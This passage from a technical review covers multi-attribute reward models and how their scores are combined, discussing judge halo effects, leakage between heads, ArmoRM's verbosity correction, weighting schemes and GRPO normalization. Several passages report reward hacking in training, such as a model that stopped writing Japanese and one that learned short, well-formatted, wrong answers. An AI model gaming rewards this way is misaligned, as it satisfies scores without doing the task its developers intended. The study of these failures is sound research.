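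Every model Li and Chaturvedi tested had a significant gap on some attributes. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the best judge overall, the correlation with human scores differed between the two groups by 0.20 on average for news summaries and by 0.09 for conversations. Telling a judge to ignore the other attributes changed the gap by 0.003 or less for the three models they tried this on. Rating all the attributes in one request made the gap slightly larger for one of the three, clearly larger for another and slightly smaller for the third.

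This is consistent with Sunkavalli's result because the two studies measure different things. Separate requests may stop one score from pulling another towards it within a single answer, but a judge can still mark a summary down for relevance because it is clumsily written.

Li and Chaturvedi deleted off-topic remarks from the judge's reasoning and asked for a new score, which cut the average gap by about 0.02. FActScore, which splits a summary into single facts and checks each one against the source document, worked better. Its gap was 0.05 to 0.06 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for an ordinary judge rating the same attribute. Narrow questions make it harder for an overall impression to affect the score, but not every attribute can be split into facts.

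All of this assumes the human scores are correct. Li and Chaturvedi argue that the annotators were largely free of halo because they agreed with each other equally well in both groups. That is weak evidence, since annotators who share the same halo will also agree.

Some judges barely distinguish attributes. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge responses to Arena Hard's prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Scores for most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, although the judges were told not to mix the criteria. The judges gave every score in one pass. When Feuer and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot but the chatbots' ranking stayed the same.

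Completeness and conciseness are unlikely to go together that closely, so halo is a reasonable suspicion. Part of the correlation may be real, because a strong chatbot can be better than a weak one on every criterion. A single overall impression also can't fully explain every judge's scores. If it did, the five scores would predict the overall verdict well, but they left about 90% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini.

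Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, found judges whose overall scores were much more closely related to their attribute scores. Across four models judging summaries, dialogues and essays, the attribute scores explained between 76% and 93% of the variation in overall scores. But the attributes that most influenced the models' overall scores were not the ones that most influenced people's. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Bhat and Varma also damaged one attribute of a text at a time, and found that a close relation between attribute scores and overall scores did not guarantee that a judge would react to the damage. A developer therefore can't take a formula that predicts the overall score well as proof that the attribute scores measure what their names suggest.

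### Overlapping rubrics

Two attributes can also share content because their definitions overlap. Under UltraFeedback's rubrics, a response that confidently gives a false date loses marks for truthfulness, because the date is wrong, and for honesty, because the response shows no uncertainty. Both of GPT-4's low scores are correct, and heads that learn to reproduce them are accurate. But it would be a mistake to read the two scores as evidence of two separate faults.

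Rubric design may matter more than the choice of model. In Bhat and Varma's study, the structure that the rubric imposed explained 17 times as much of the variation in how judges combined attributes as the choice of model did.

### A shared backbone

Even with perfect raters and distinct rubrics, heads that read the same features can end up giving similar scores. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the backbone's features, the covariance between two linear heads' scores is

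$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat r_i,\hat r_j)=w_i^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_j.$$

Suppose the backbone has only two features, which are uncorrelated. One tracks general quality and has a variance of 4, and the other has a variance of 1. One head has weights $(1,1)$ and another has weights $(1,-1)$. Their scores have a correlation of 0.6 even though the weight vectors are orthogonal, because the covariance between the scores is $4-1=3$ and each score has a variance of 5. Both scores mostly reflect general quality because that feature varies more.

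ArmoRM's backbone had already learned to predict overall choices between responses, so a large general-quality component is likely. Some related evidence comes from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software package for examining the insides of reward models. Nadaf computed one direction each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, then measured the cosines of the angles between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork, a reward model with a single head. Since Skywork has no separate heads, the directions presumably come from the models' internal activations and not from the weights of ArmoRM's heads. This overlap makes leakage easier, but as the example with two features shows, angles alone can't establish how similar the scores are.

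Training a separate reward model for each attribute may not give each attribute its own set of neurons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares a reward model trained for helpfulness with one trained for harmlessness, and identifies the neurons that matter most for each objective. Of the neurons on at least one list, about 50% were on both. If each list had 300 neurons, they would share 200. This overlap doesn't measure leakage, because two objectives can use the same neurons and still produce different scores.

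### Traces of the source

A head can also learn to recognise where a response came from. This is most likely when a head trains on several sources that differ in severity. Take the earlier example in which HelpSteer's annotators rate a certain kind of response 0.75 for helpfulness and GPT-4 rates it 0.50. A single head trained on both sources can reduce its errors by guessing the source from the text. Long business documents in the prompt point to HelpSteer, for instance. If the chance that a response comes from HelpSteer is $p$, the best prediction is

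$$0.50+0.25\,p.$$

A response that looks 80% likely to be from HelpSteer gets a score of 0.70, and one that looks 20% likely gets 0.55. The difference has nothing to do with helpfulness. After training, responses to users who attach long documents would score higher without being more helpful.

Almost all of ArmoRM's heads were trained on one dataset each, which prevents this shortcut, because a feature that is the same for every training example can't help to predict the ratings. But a dataset can contain responses from several sources. Seventeen models wrote UltraFeedback's responses, and some were much better than others. If the best models used neat headings, for example, a head could learn to reward headings. It would then overrate responses from a weak model that imitated the style.

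### ArmoRM's verbosity correction

Length is the surface feature that developers worry about most. In ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues found that most heads' scores were highly correlated with those of the verbosity head. Any sum of the scores with positive weights would therefore favour wordy responses. Before combining the scores, they replaced each one with

$$r_i' = r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}},$$

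and chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses.

They used the Spearman correlation, which compares how two sets of scores rank the responses. There is no simple formula for $\lambda_i$ in that case, so one has to search for it. With the ordinary Pearson correlation there is a formula:

$$\lambda_i=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_v},$$

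where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two heads' scores and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations. Suppose that a head has a correlation of 0.5 with verbosity, and that the standard deviations are 0.20 for the head and 0.25 for verbosity. Then $\lambda_i=0.5\times0.20/0.25=0.4$. A response that scores 0.25 higher on verbosity loses 0.10 from its other score.

The correction is only right for data that resemble UltraFeedback. Suppose that the developer uses the model on responses where the correlation is 0.06, as it was between helpfulness and verbosity ratings in HelpSteer2, and that the standard deviations are the same as before. The corrected score's correlation with verbosity is now

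$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma_i-\lambda_i\sigma_v}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\lambda_i^2\sigma_v^2-2\lambda_i\rho\,\sigma_i\sigma_v}}
=\frac{0.012-0.100}{\sqrt{0.0476}}\approx-0.40.$$

A correction meant to remove a preference for wordy responses has produced a fairly strong preference for terse ones.

A second mismatch is that the verbosity head learned from HelpSteer's annotators, who never rated UltraFeedback's responses. Its scores on those responses are extrapolations, and each $\lambda_i$ depends on them. After the correction, every score also includes a multiple of the verbosity score, so an error in the verbosity score shifts all the others. If two heads are uncorrelated with each other and with verbosity, correcting both with the numbers above gives their scores a correlation of 0.2.

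Zero correlation is also a questionable target. GPT-4 may have rated some of UltraFeedback's longer responses higher because they were more complete, and the correction removes this deserved difference along with any undeserved bonus for length. A score can also depend on verbosity while having zero correlation with it, for example if medium-length responses always score best.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, deal with the last problem by fitting a curve. For each response, they estimate the average reward of responses of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length, and subtract it from the response's reward. Across 33 reward models, this raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, with effects on individual models ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. A fixed penalty per character raised the average by 2.2 points. They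 fit the curve to the same responses they correct, so they avoid ArmoRM's problem of setting the correction on one dataset and using it on another. The method assumes that length is unrelated to true quality on average, so it also overcorrects where longer responses really are better.

Other researchers build the separation into the reward model. *ODIN* (2024) trains one head for length and another for quality, with an extra loss that pushes the two apart. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the weights of a finished head. It finds the direction in the backbone's features that varies with an unwanted attribute, and then shifts the head's weights along that direction. ArmoRM's correction is a weight edit as well, because the heads are linear:

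$$r_i'=(w_i-\lambda_i w_{\text{verbosity}})^{\top}f(x,y)$$

The methods differ in how large an edit they make. BiasReducer picks the edit that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out choices within a set budget. This seems the safer rule because it limits how much real quality the edit can remove, at least as far as the held-out choices reflect that quality.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

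The closest research on leakage comes from another field, the study of *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict human-readable concepts and then predict a final label from them. For example, a model might predict the colour of a bird's wings and the shape of its beak, then use those to name the species. As with a reward vector, the appeal is that someone can read and correct the intermediate values.

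Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage between two concepts as the extra information that their predicted values carry about each other, compared with their true values:

$$\text{leakage}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;N(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-N(c_i,c_j)\big),$$

where $N$ is the information that two quantities share, scaled by how uncertain they are:

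$$N(a,b)=\frac{I(a,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}.$$

$I$ is the mutual information between two quantities, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of one quantity. $\hat c_i$ is the predicted value of concept $i$, and $c_i$ is the true value. Unlike a plain correlation between heads, the subtraction accounts for concepts that really are related.

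Accuracy is a poor guide to leakage, which is extra information hidden in a model's concept scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a set of simple images, and both predicted the concepts and the final labels almost perfectly. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should not reduce accuracy. One model was unaffected, but the other was then 67 percentage points less accurate than a classifier trained on the true concepts, because it had relied on the leaked information.

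When a developer trains the concepts and the label together, the concept scores pick up hidden information because it helps predict the label and so lowers the label's loss. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured this leakage in four types of concept model, and in each of them the concepts leaked more about the label than about one another.

This pressure was mostly absent when Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's heads, because they froze the backbone and trained each head only on its own ratings. Any that remained would have come from the backbone's earlier training on choices. The risk is greater when the backbone trains on choices and ratings together, as in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. The paper's theory assumes that attribute scores correlate positively with overall preference, and its method benefits from that correlation.

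Leakage doesn't always hurt performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that final predictions can be much less accurate when they are based on the concepts alone. A leaky reward vector might likewise rank responses better than a clean one, though it would be a worse explanation of the ranking.

A developer can't apply the formula directly to a reward model, because ratings are much noisier than the concept labels of a bird or a coloured shape. Suppose two attributes' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 and each rating has a reliability of 0.7, with independent errors. Perfect heads would predict the average ratings, which are free of those errors, so their predictions would have a correlation of $0.5/0.7=0.71$. Comparing 0.71 with 0.5 would wrongly suggest leakage. The fair comparison is with the correlation between ratings averaged over many raters.

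### Tests for a merged model

One way to look for traces of the source is to try to predict, from the reward vector alone, which dataset a response came from. Success wouldn't prove leakage, because BeaverTails contains more unsafe responses than HelpSteer, so even accurate safety scores would help identify the dataset. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) addresses a similar problem by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, then measuring how much better the second one does. To apply this to a reward model, the developer would need responses from every dataset with ratings on every attribute, averaged over several raters to reduce noise. If the heads' scores identify the dataset better than those ratings do, the heads are probably picking up something besides the attributes.

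The developer can run a more specific test on the same jointly rated responses by taking those that raters considered equally honest and checking whether the honesty head scores the more verbose ones higher. This test also needs several raters per response. A single honesty rating is noisy, so responses with the same rating often differ in honesty. If honesty is also correlated with verbosity, even a perfect head's scores will seem to depend on verbosity. The developer can also check whether ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads agree with each other more than either agrees with a different head, such as correctness. If they don't, at least one of them is probably measuring something other than helpfulness.

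The most direct test is to edit the responses, which requires no new ratings, but it is hard to change one attribute without changing others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses and found that it also fixed typos, whatever the instruction. One example tested whether beginning a film review with a vowel affected its reward. A review that began with a vowel and was full of typos had a reward of −7.6, which rose to −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant. The increase makes it look as if the reward model penalizes opening vowels, but the corrected typos could also explain it.

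The solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review so that it began with a vowel again, this time without typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, which is surely correct. The method works as long as the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and their effect on the reward is additive. That may fail for some attributes, since making a response longer, for instance, can introduce errors that making it shorter would not.

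With this method, the effect of length on several leading reward models was much smaller than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. Some of the apparent length bias may therefore reflect a real link between length and quality in the test data, and correcting for all of it would be a mistake.

Reber and colleagues included ArmoRM but measured only its combined score. Nadaf tested ArmoRM for length bias with only three pairs of responses, and also used one overall direction instead of the separate heads. No published test seems to have edited one attribute and recorded the change in the score from each of ArmoRM's 19 heads, or done the same for a similar merged model.

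Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that rate, rewriting 1,000 responses of similar length twice for each of 19 attributes would cost about $46. The result would be a table with a row for each edited attribute and a column for each head. Before looking at it, the developer would have to write down which heads' scores should change with each edit. For example, correcting a false claim should raise the helpfulness score, but lengthening a response should not raise the safety score.

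## Turning the vector into one score

To pick the better of two responses, or to train a chat model by reinforcement learning, a developer usually needs one number per response. The common way to get it from a reward vector is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y),$$

where $r_i$ is the score from head $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Researchers call this step *scalarization*.

### Where the weights come from

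A developer can choose the weights by hand. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model whose developers added a length reward to the main reward with an explicit weight. Such sums need manual tuning, and the rewards in them can push the model toward conflicting behaviors.

The simplest choice is to weight all heads equally, as Wang and colleagues do in *Diffusion Reward Models*. The heads whose scores vary most then have the most influence on which response wins.

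Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, derive the weights from the ratings themselves. They had a Llama 3 model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination, and checked how often each rule's ratings favoured the response that people had preferred. Rules with more evenly spread ratings did worse. The measure of spread is entropy,

$$H_k=-\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z),$$

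where $p_k(z)$ is the share of responses that got rating $z$ on rule $k$. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93. ENCORE therefore sets

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},$$

with $\tau=2$ by default. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 1.5. The method needs no extra training, and on RewardBench's safety tasks it scored 88.5, against 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gate like ArmoRM's.

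Ten rules and one rater are weak evidence for a general law, though. A head that put responses in the right order and spread them evenly over five ratings would have the highest possible entropy and get the smallest weight. Li and colleagues prove that fitting the weights to choices gives a high-entropy rule almost no weight, but their proof assumes that the rule rates preferred responses no higher than rejected ones, which would make it useless whatever its entropy.

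Merging sources also causes a problem when their rating scales differ. A True-or-False rating has an entropy of at most 0.69, and a five-point rating has an entropy of at most 1.61. If raters chose every option on each scale equally often, ENCORE would give the True-or-False head about 1.6 times the weight of the five-point head just because its scale is coarser. Li and colleagues didn't have this problem because one judge rated all ten rules.

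### ArmoRM's gating layer

Wang and colleagues consider any fixed set of weights too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little when a student wants help with mathematics. ArmoRM therefore has a *gating layer*, a small network with three hidden layers that reads the backbone's summary of the prompt, $f(x)$, and outputs 19 weights. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1:

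$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}},\qquad R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,r_i'(x,y).$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the network's raw output for head $i$, and $r_i'$ is that head's score after the verbosity correction. The gate takes only the prompt as input, so all responses to one prompt get the same weights.

Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the heads, then trained the gate on overall choices between responses, with the loss

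$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)]\big).$$

The extra parameter $\beta$ is there because the heads' scores mostly lie between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, so two totals may differ by only a few hundredths. Training starts with $\beta=100$, which turns a difference of 0.02 into an 88% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

The choices came from ten datasets totaling about a million pairs. The largest is UltraFeedback (340,000), followed by the Prometheus 2 preference collection (200,000), HH-RLHF (157,000), SHP (93,000), PRM-Phase-2 (80,000), CodeUltraFeedback (50,000) and HelpSteer (37,000). The rest are PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and two small Argilla datasets.

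### Standardizing is a choice of weights

Suppose two heads score responses from 0 to 1. Response A gets 0.80 and 0.60, and response B gets 0.60 and 0.75. With equal weights, A scores higher. A developer might think the second head has too little influence because its scores hardly vary, and so divide each head's scores by their standard deviation over a large sample, say 0.25 for the first head and 0.10 for the second.

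| | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| B, original scores | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| A, divided by standard deviation | 3.2 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| B, divided by standard deviation | 2.4 | 7.5 | 9.9 |

Now B wins, although neither response has changed. Dividing by 0.25 and 0.10 is the same as multiplying by 4 and 10, so "equal weights" after standardizing are weights of 29% and 71% on the original scores. (Full standardization also subtracts each head's average, but that takes the same amount off both responses.)

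Response A leads by 0.20 on the first attribute and B leads by 0.15 on the second, so A wins whenever the first head's weight is more than 0.75 times the second's. The weights should depend on how much each attribute matters, which standard deviations don't measure. As with HelpSteer2's coherence ratings, the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a narrow spread is a distortion worth correcting or a real similarity between the responses.

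The ranking of A and B also depends on which other responses are in the sample. If the developer draws a new sample and both standard deviations come out at 0.20, A wins again.

### What fitted weights absorb

Mismatched units do much less damage if the weights come from data, and this is the best defence of merging sources without calibrating them first. Suppose a developer collects overall choices between responses and fits the weights to them:

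$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,[r_i(A)-r_i(B)]\Big).$$

If one head's scores were four times as large, its best-fitting weight would be a quarter as large, and the total would stay the same. Any constant added to a head's scores cancels in the subtraction. The fit therefore corrects for any linear difference between the sources' scales without anchor items.

Different scale parameters turned the same true difference of 1 into a learned gap of 2 in the Bradley-Terry head trained on experts' safety choices and 0.5 in the head trained on crowdworkers' helpfulness choices. If the people who make the overall choices value a unit of safety as much as a unit of helpfulness, the fitted weights for safety and helpfulness will have a ratio of 1 to 4, and each true unit will add the same amount to the total. The developer can fit these weights without knowing either scale parameter.

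ArmoRM's gate can correct for differences in rating scale between attributes, because its formula allows any ratio between two positive weights and $\beta$ sets the overall size. Offsets cancel even though the weights change from prompt to prompt, because all responses to a prompt share the same weights. So for picking the best of several responses to one prompt, it doesn't matter whether 0.7 from HelpSteer's annotators means the same as 0.7 from GPT-4.

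A fitted weight is hard to interpret because it reflects the head's unit as well as the attribute's importance. The large weight that ArmoRM put on code complexity for a question about synonyms therefore isn't proof that code complexity mattered. Weights are even harder to interpret when heads overlap. Helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, and with two heads that close, weights of 0.5 and 0.1 will predict choices about as well as 0.1 and 0.5. How the weight is split hardly matters until a chat model in training learns to raise one score without the other.

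### Where this defence stops

It doesn't apply to weights set by hand, including the equal weights in a plain mean. These weights aren't adjusted to the heads' units, so a source's scale fully affects the total.

It also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses to different prompts each get 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. If the first prompt is risky, a gate might give safety a weight of 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2, for a total of 0.82. If the second is a mathematics prompt, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 0.54. A developer who discards everything below 0.7 would keep the first response and discard the second, although the heads scored them identically. As with a single Bradley-Terry head, nothing in the training loss discourages such differences between prompts.

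A weight also can't correct a head whose scores are a curved function of the true values. Suppose three responses have true safety values of 0, 1 and 2, but the raters were reluctant to use the top of the scale and the head learned 0, 0.8 and 1.0. The first step is four times as large as the second, so any single weight overvalues the first step, undervalues the second, or both. With enough overall choices, a developer could fit a curve for each head instead of a weight, but ArmoRM's gate can't vary a weight with the level of the score.

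The most important limit is that fitting copies the trade-offs of whoever made the overall choices, so it can't establish how much a unit of safety is worth. About a third of ArmoRM's pairs come from UltraFeedback. If the average of GPT-4's four attribute scores decided the winner of each of those pairs, as it did for UltraRM, somebody had already set equal weights by hand, and the gate could only relearn those weights from those pairs.

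The gate can also learn different trade-offs for different kinds of prompt. SHP consists of votes from Reddit, so the gate may apply Reddit voters' trade-offs to a question written like a Reddit post and those of Anthropic's annotators to a prompt that resembles HH-RLHF. That could be sensible, since the two groups answered different kinds of question, but the weights depend on which datasets were available.

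### Rules that survive a change of scale

Some rules for comparing two vectors need less information than a weighted sum. Under *Pareto dominance*, one response beats another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. This rule uses only the order of the scores on each attribute. The table shows how changing the scale of a single head affects several rules.

| Rule | New zero point | New unit | Any increasing curve |
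|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Same order | Same order | Same order |
| Product of positive scores | Can change | Same order | Can change |
| Weighted sum, weights kept | Same order | Can change | Can change |
| Weighted sum, weights refitted | Same order | Same order | Can change |
| Sum of standardized scores | Same order | Same order | Can change |
| Lowest score in the vector | Can change | Can change | Can change |

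Ranking by the product of the scores has the advantage of not depending on each head's units, but the ranking can change if a head's zero point moves. In the example, A's product is 0.48 and B's is 0.45, and doubling the second head's scores doubles both, so A still wins. If the second head never scores below 0.5 and the developer subtracts 0.5 so that its scale starts at 0, A's product falls to 0.08 and B's to 0.15, so B wins.

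Pareto dominance survives everything but seldom settles anything. It can't rank A and B, since each leads on one attribute. If ArmoRM's 19 scores were independent, one of two random responses would dominate the other about once in 262,000 pairs. (The scores are strongly correlated, so the real figure must be much higher.)

Afrin and Shihab (2026) warn in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that converting scores to ranks doesn't by itself justify adding scores from different judges. Adding ranks assumes that every step in rank is worth the same, which is no better founded than assuming the same of steps in the original scores.

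Economists have studied the same problem with people in place of attributes. If a policy makes Ann better off and Ben worse off, adding up the effects requires a common unit for Ann's gain and Ben's loss. It doesn't require knowing which of them was better off at the start, just as a weighted sum doesn't need the heads to share a zero point. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) describes the conditions that theorists impose on such judgments as constraints on information. If a ranking must stay the same under some change in the numbers, it can't use any information that the change destroys. A developer who says that every head's unit is arbitrary therefore rules out comparing units across heads, which a weighted sum requires.

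Few ways of combining attribute scores are possible if the attributes share no unit or zero point. Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1951, and Amartya Sen extended it in a 1970 book to utilities that have meaningful intervals but no common unit or zero point. Applied to attributes, the result covers rules that can rank any set of three or more responses, place a response above any other it beats on every attribute, and compare two responses using only their own scores. If the rankings must stay the same whenever any attribute's unit or zero point changes, such a rule has to follow one attribute and ignore the rest, except perhaps to break ties. Standardized scores avoid this restriction because they use other responses to set the unit, so two responses are no longer compared using only their own scores.

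Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, points out that people often make judgments that require some comparability but not full comparability. For example, one can say that the Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned, even without an exact exchange rate between their feelings. Likewise, a developer may be sure only that the first head's weight should be between 0.9 and 2 times the second's. Response A then wins, because it scores higher whenever the ratio is above 0.75. If the developer is sure only of a range from 0.5 to 2, the two responses are unranked, and a person could compare them.

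The comparison with welfare economics is imperfect because a developer can decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, whereas nobody can decide how much one person's happiness is worth relative to another's.

### Normalizing rewards during training

Reinforcement learning adds a step that can change the weights without anyone intending it. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the chat model write a group of responses to each prompt, often eight or sixteen. It then gives response $j$ an *advantage*,

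$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)},$$

and makes responses with positive advantages more likely. Developers with several rewards usually add them up first and apply this formula to the total.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantage then depends mostly on the rewards that vary most. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

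They saw the consequences when they trained a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese altogether. One of its English outputs got 0.99 for readability. The remedy in MO-GRPO is to normalize each reward within the group before adding:

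$$A_j=\sum_i\frac{r_{i,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)}.$$

Both correlations in the two-reward example then become 0.71. A language-model judge preferred the resulting translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary GRPO.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes nearly the same method for a different reason. Suppose each response can earn two rewards of 1. If two responses have totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better response has earned both rewards. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch to keep their size stable.

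Both methods repeat the reversal of A and B, but they compute standard deviations from a handful of responses instead of a large sample. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that separate normalization can give different advantages to responses whose weighted sums are equal. *BalCapRL* correctly describes this as extra information, but training also stops following the weighted sum that the developer wrote down, because the effective weights are different for every prompt.

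Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise when an attribute barely matters for a prompt. Suppose four responses to a request for a soup recipe get safety scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The differences are surely noise, but dividing by their standard deviation of 0.007 gives the highest-scoring response a safety advantage of 1.41. A recipe could get the same advantage for being far more helpful than the others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this effect for a single reward and reports better results without the division when scores are dense and noisy, as reward-model scores tend to be.

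*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the summed reward in the numerator and changes only the denominator, which uses correlations between rewards instead of covariances so that a reward with a large scale can't dominate it. The plain sum still determines the order of responses in a group, so any hidden weights in that sum still affect the order.

### When the weights fail to steer

Even with sensible units, changing a weight may not change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for each goal. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Its answers became clearly longer only when the weight was lowered to 0.25. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learned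 to keep them short at almost any weight.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave equal weights to rewards for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers. By the end of training, its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 37.5%, down from 55.9% before training.

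No reward was faulty, and a short, correct answer would have earned the highest total. But once nearly every response in a group is wrong, GRPO has few correct ones to reinforce, so training gets stuck. Doubling the weight on accuracy relative to each of the other rewards raised final accuracy to only 45.9%.

Yuan and colleagues' solution, AMRP, adjusts the weights during training. It raises the weight of any reward that is low compared with the others, unstable, or no longer improving, and this brought accuracy up to 60.7%. Comparing average scores across rewards is a problem for a merged reward vector because it assumes the rewards have comparable scales. A head trained on harsh raters would appear to score low on its attribute, and AMRP would give it extra weight.

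They also tried AMRP with ArmoRM's heads for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average score was 79.5 out of 100, compared with 78.9 with equal weights. They attributed the tiny size of the gain to the strong correlation between the three heads. All three heads come from HelpSteer, so this didn't test mixed sources. The same heads were also used for the final scoring, so any error they share would have gone unnoticed.

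### Optimizing against shared errors

A chat model in training, or a developer who keeps the best of many responses, looks for high totals. Some totals are high because the response is good and others because the heads have overrated it, and the search finds both. Afrin and Shihab work out how bad this can get when several judges score the same quality and a developer keeps the response with the highest average score out of $K$. If the error in the average has variance $v$, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

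$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, leaving aside any constant error for the prompt, which doesn't affect which response wins. The bound assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. It also holds for any fixed weighted sum, with $v$ as the variance of the weighted error.

In the earlier example of averaging 19 heads, suppose each head's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10.

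| What the developer uses | Standard deviation of the error | Limit for best of 16 | Limit for best of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.100 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Average of 19, independent errors | 0.023 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Average of 19, errors correlated at 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Averaging helps in both cases, but a correlation of 0.3 between the heads' errors more than doubles the error that the search can exploit. Adding more heads then helps little, because even infinitely many would leave 55% of a single head's error.

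Disagreement among the heads won't expose a shared error, because the error moves all their scores the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate an error common to all judges from a real difference in quality. In a model like ArmoRM, where every head reads the same $f(x,y)$, a fluent but false answer could raise correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness together, and a developer could mistake that agreement for evidence of quality. Detecting the error requires an outside check, such as a known answer or a careful human rating.

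They also tested five existing judges on school mathematics problems. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and for 37% of the problems at least one answer was correct. The answer with the highest average score was correct for only 10% of the problems. None of the other rules they tried did clearly better, including weights fitted to the judges' error covariances. Averaging did reduce the inflation in the winning answer's score. In a separate audit, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The comparison between rules is weak evidence because so few answers were correct, but it gives no reason to expect much from more sophisticated weights when judges share errors.

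### Keeping the scores apart

Some developers choose between scores instead of adding them. For its 2023 chat model Llama 2, Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During reinforcement learning, a response got its safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and its helpfulness score otherwise. This rule needs no exchange rate between helpfulness and safety, but it still puts both scores on one scale. If the rule is taken literally, then on a prompt not marked as risky, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.12 would score higher than a safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.08.

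A constraint is cleaner. The developer sets a floor for one attribute and, among the responses that meet it, picks the one that scores highest on the other. A floor of 0.65 on the second attribute rules out A, so B wins, but with a floor of 0.55 both qualify and A wins. The choice depends only on the order of the scores and the position of the floor, so any increasing change of scale leaves it the same as long as the developer converts the floor too. Experts may also find it easier to say whether a response is safe enough than to say how much helpfulness a point of safety is worth. But the floor has to mean the same thing on every prompt, which a Bradley-Terry head doesn't guarantee, and the method gives no credit for safety above the floor.

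In training, a developer can apply a floor $c$ to the average safety score by maximizing

$$E[r_{\text{help}}]+\lambda\,\big(E[r_{\text{safe}}]-c\big)$$

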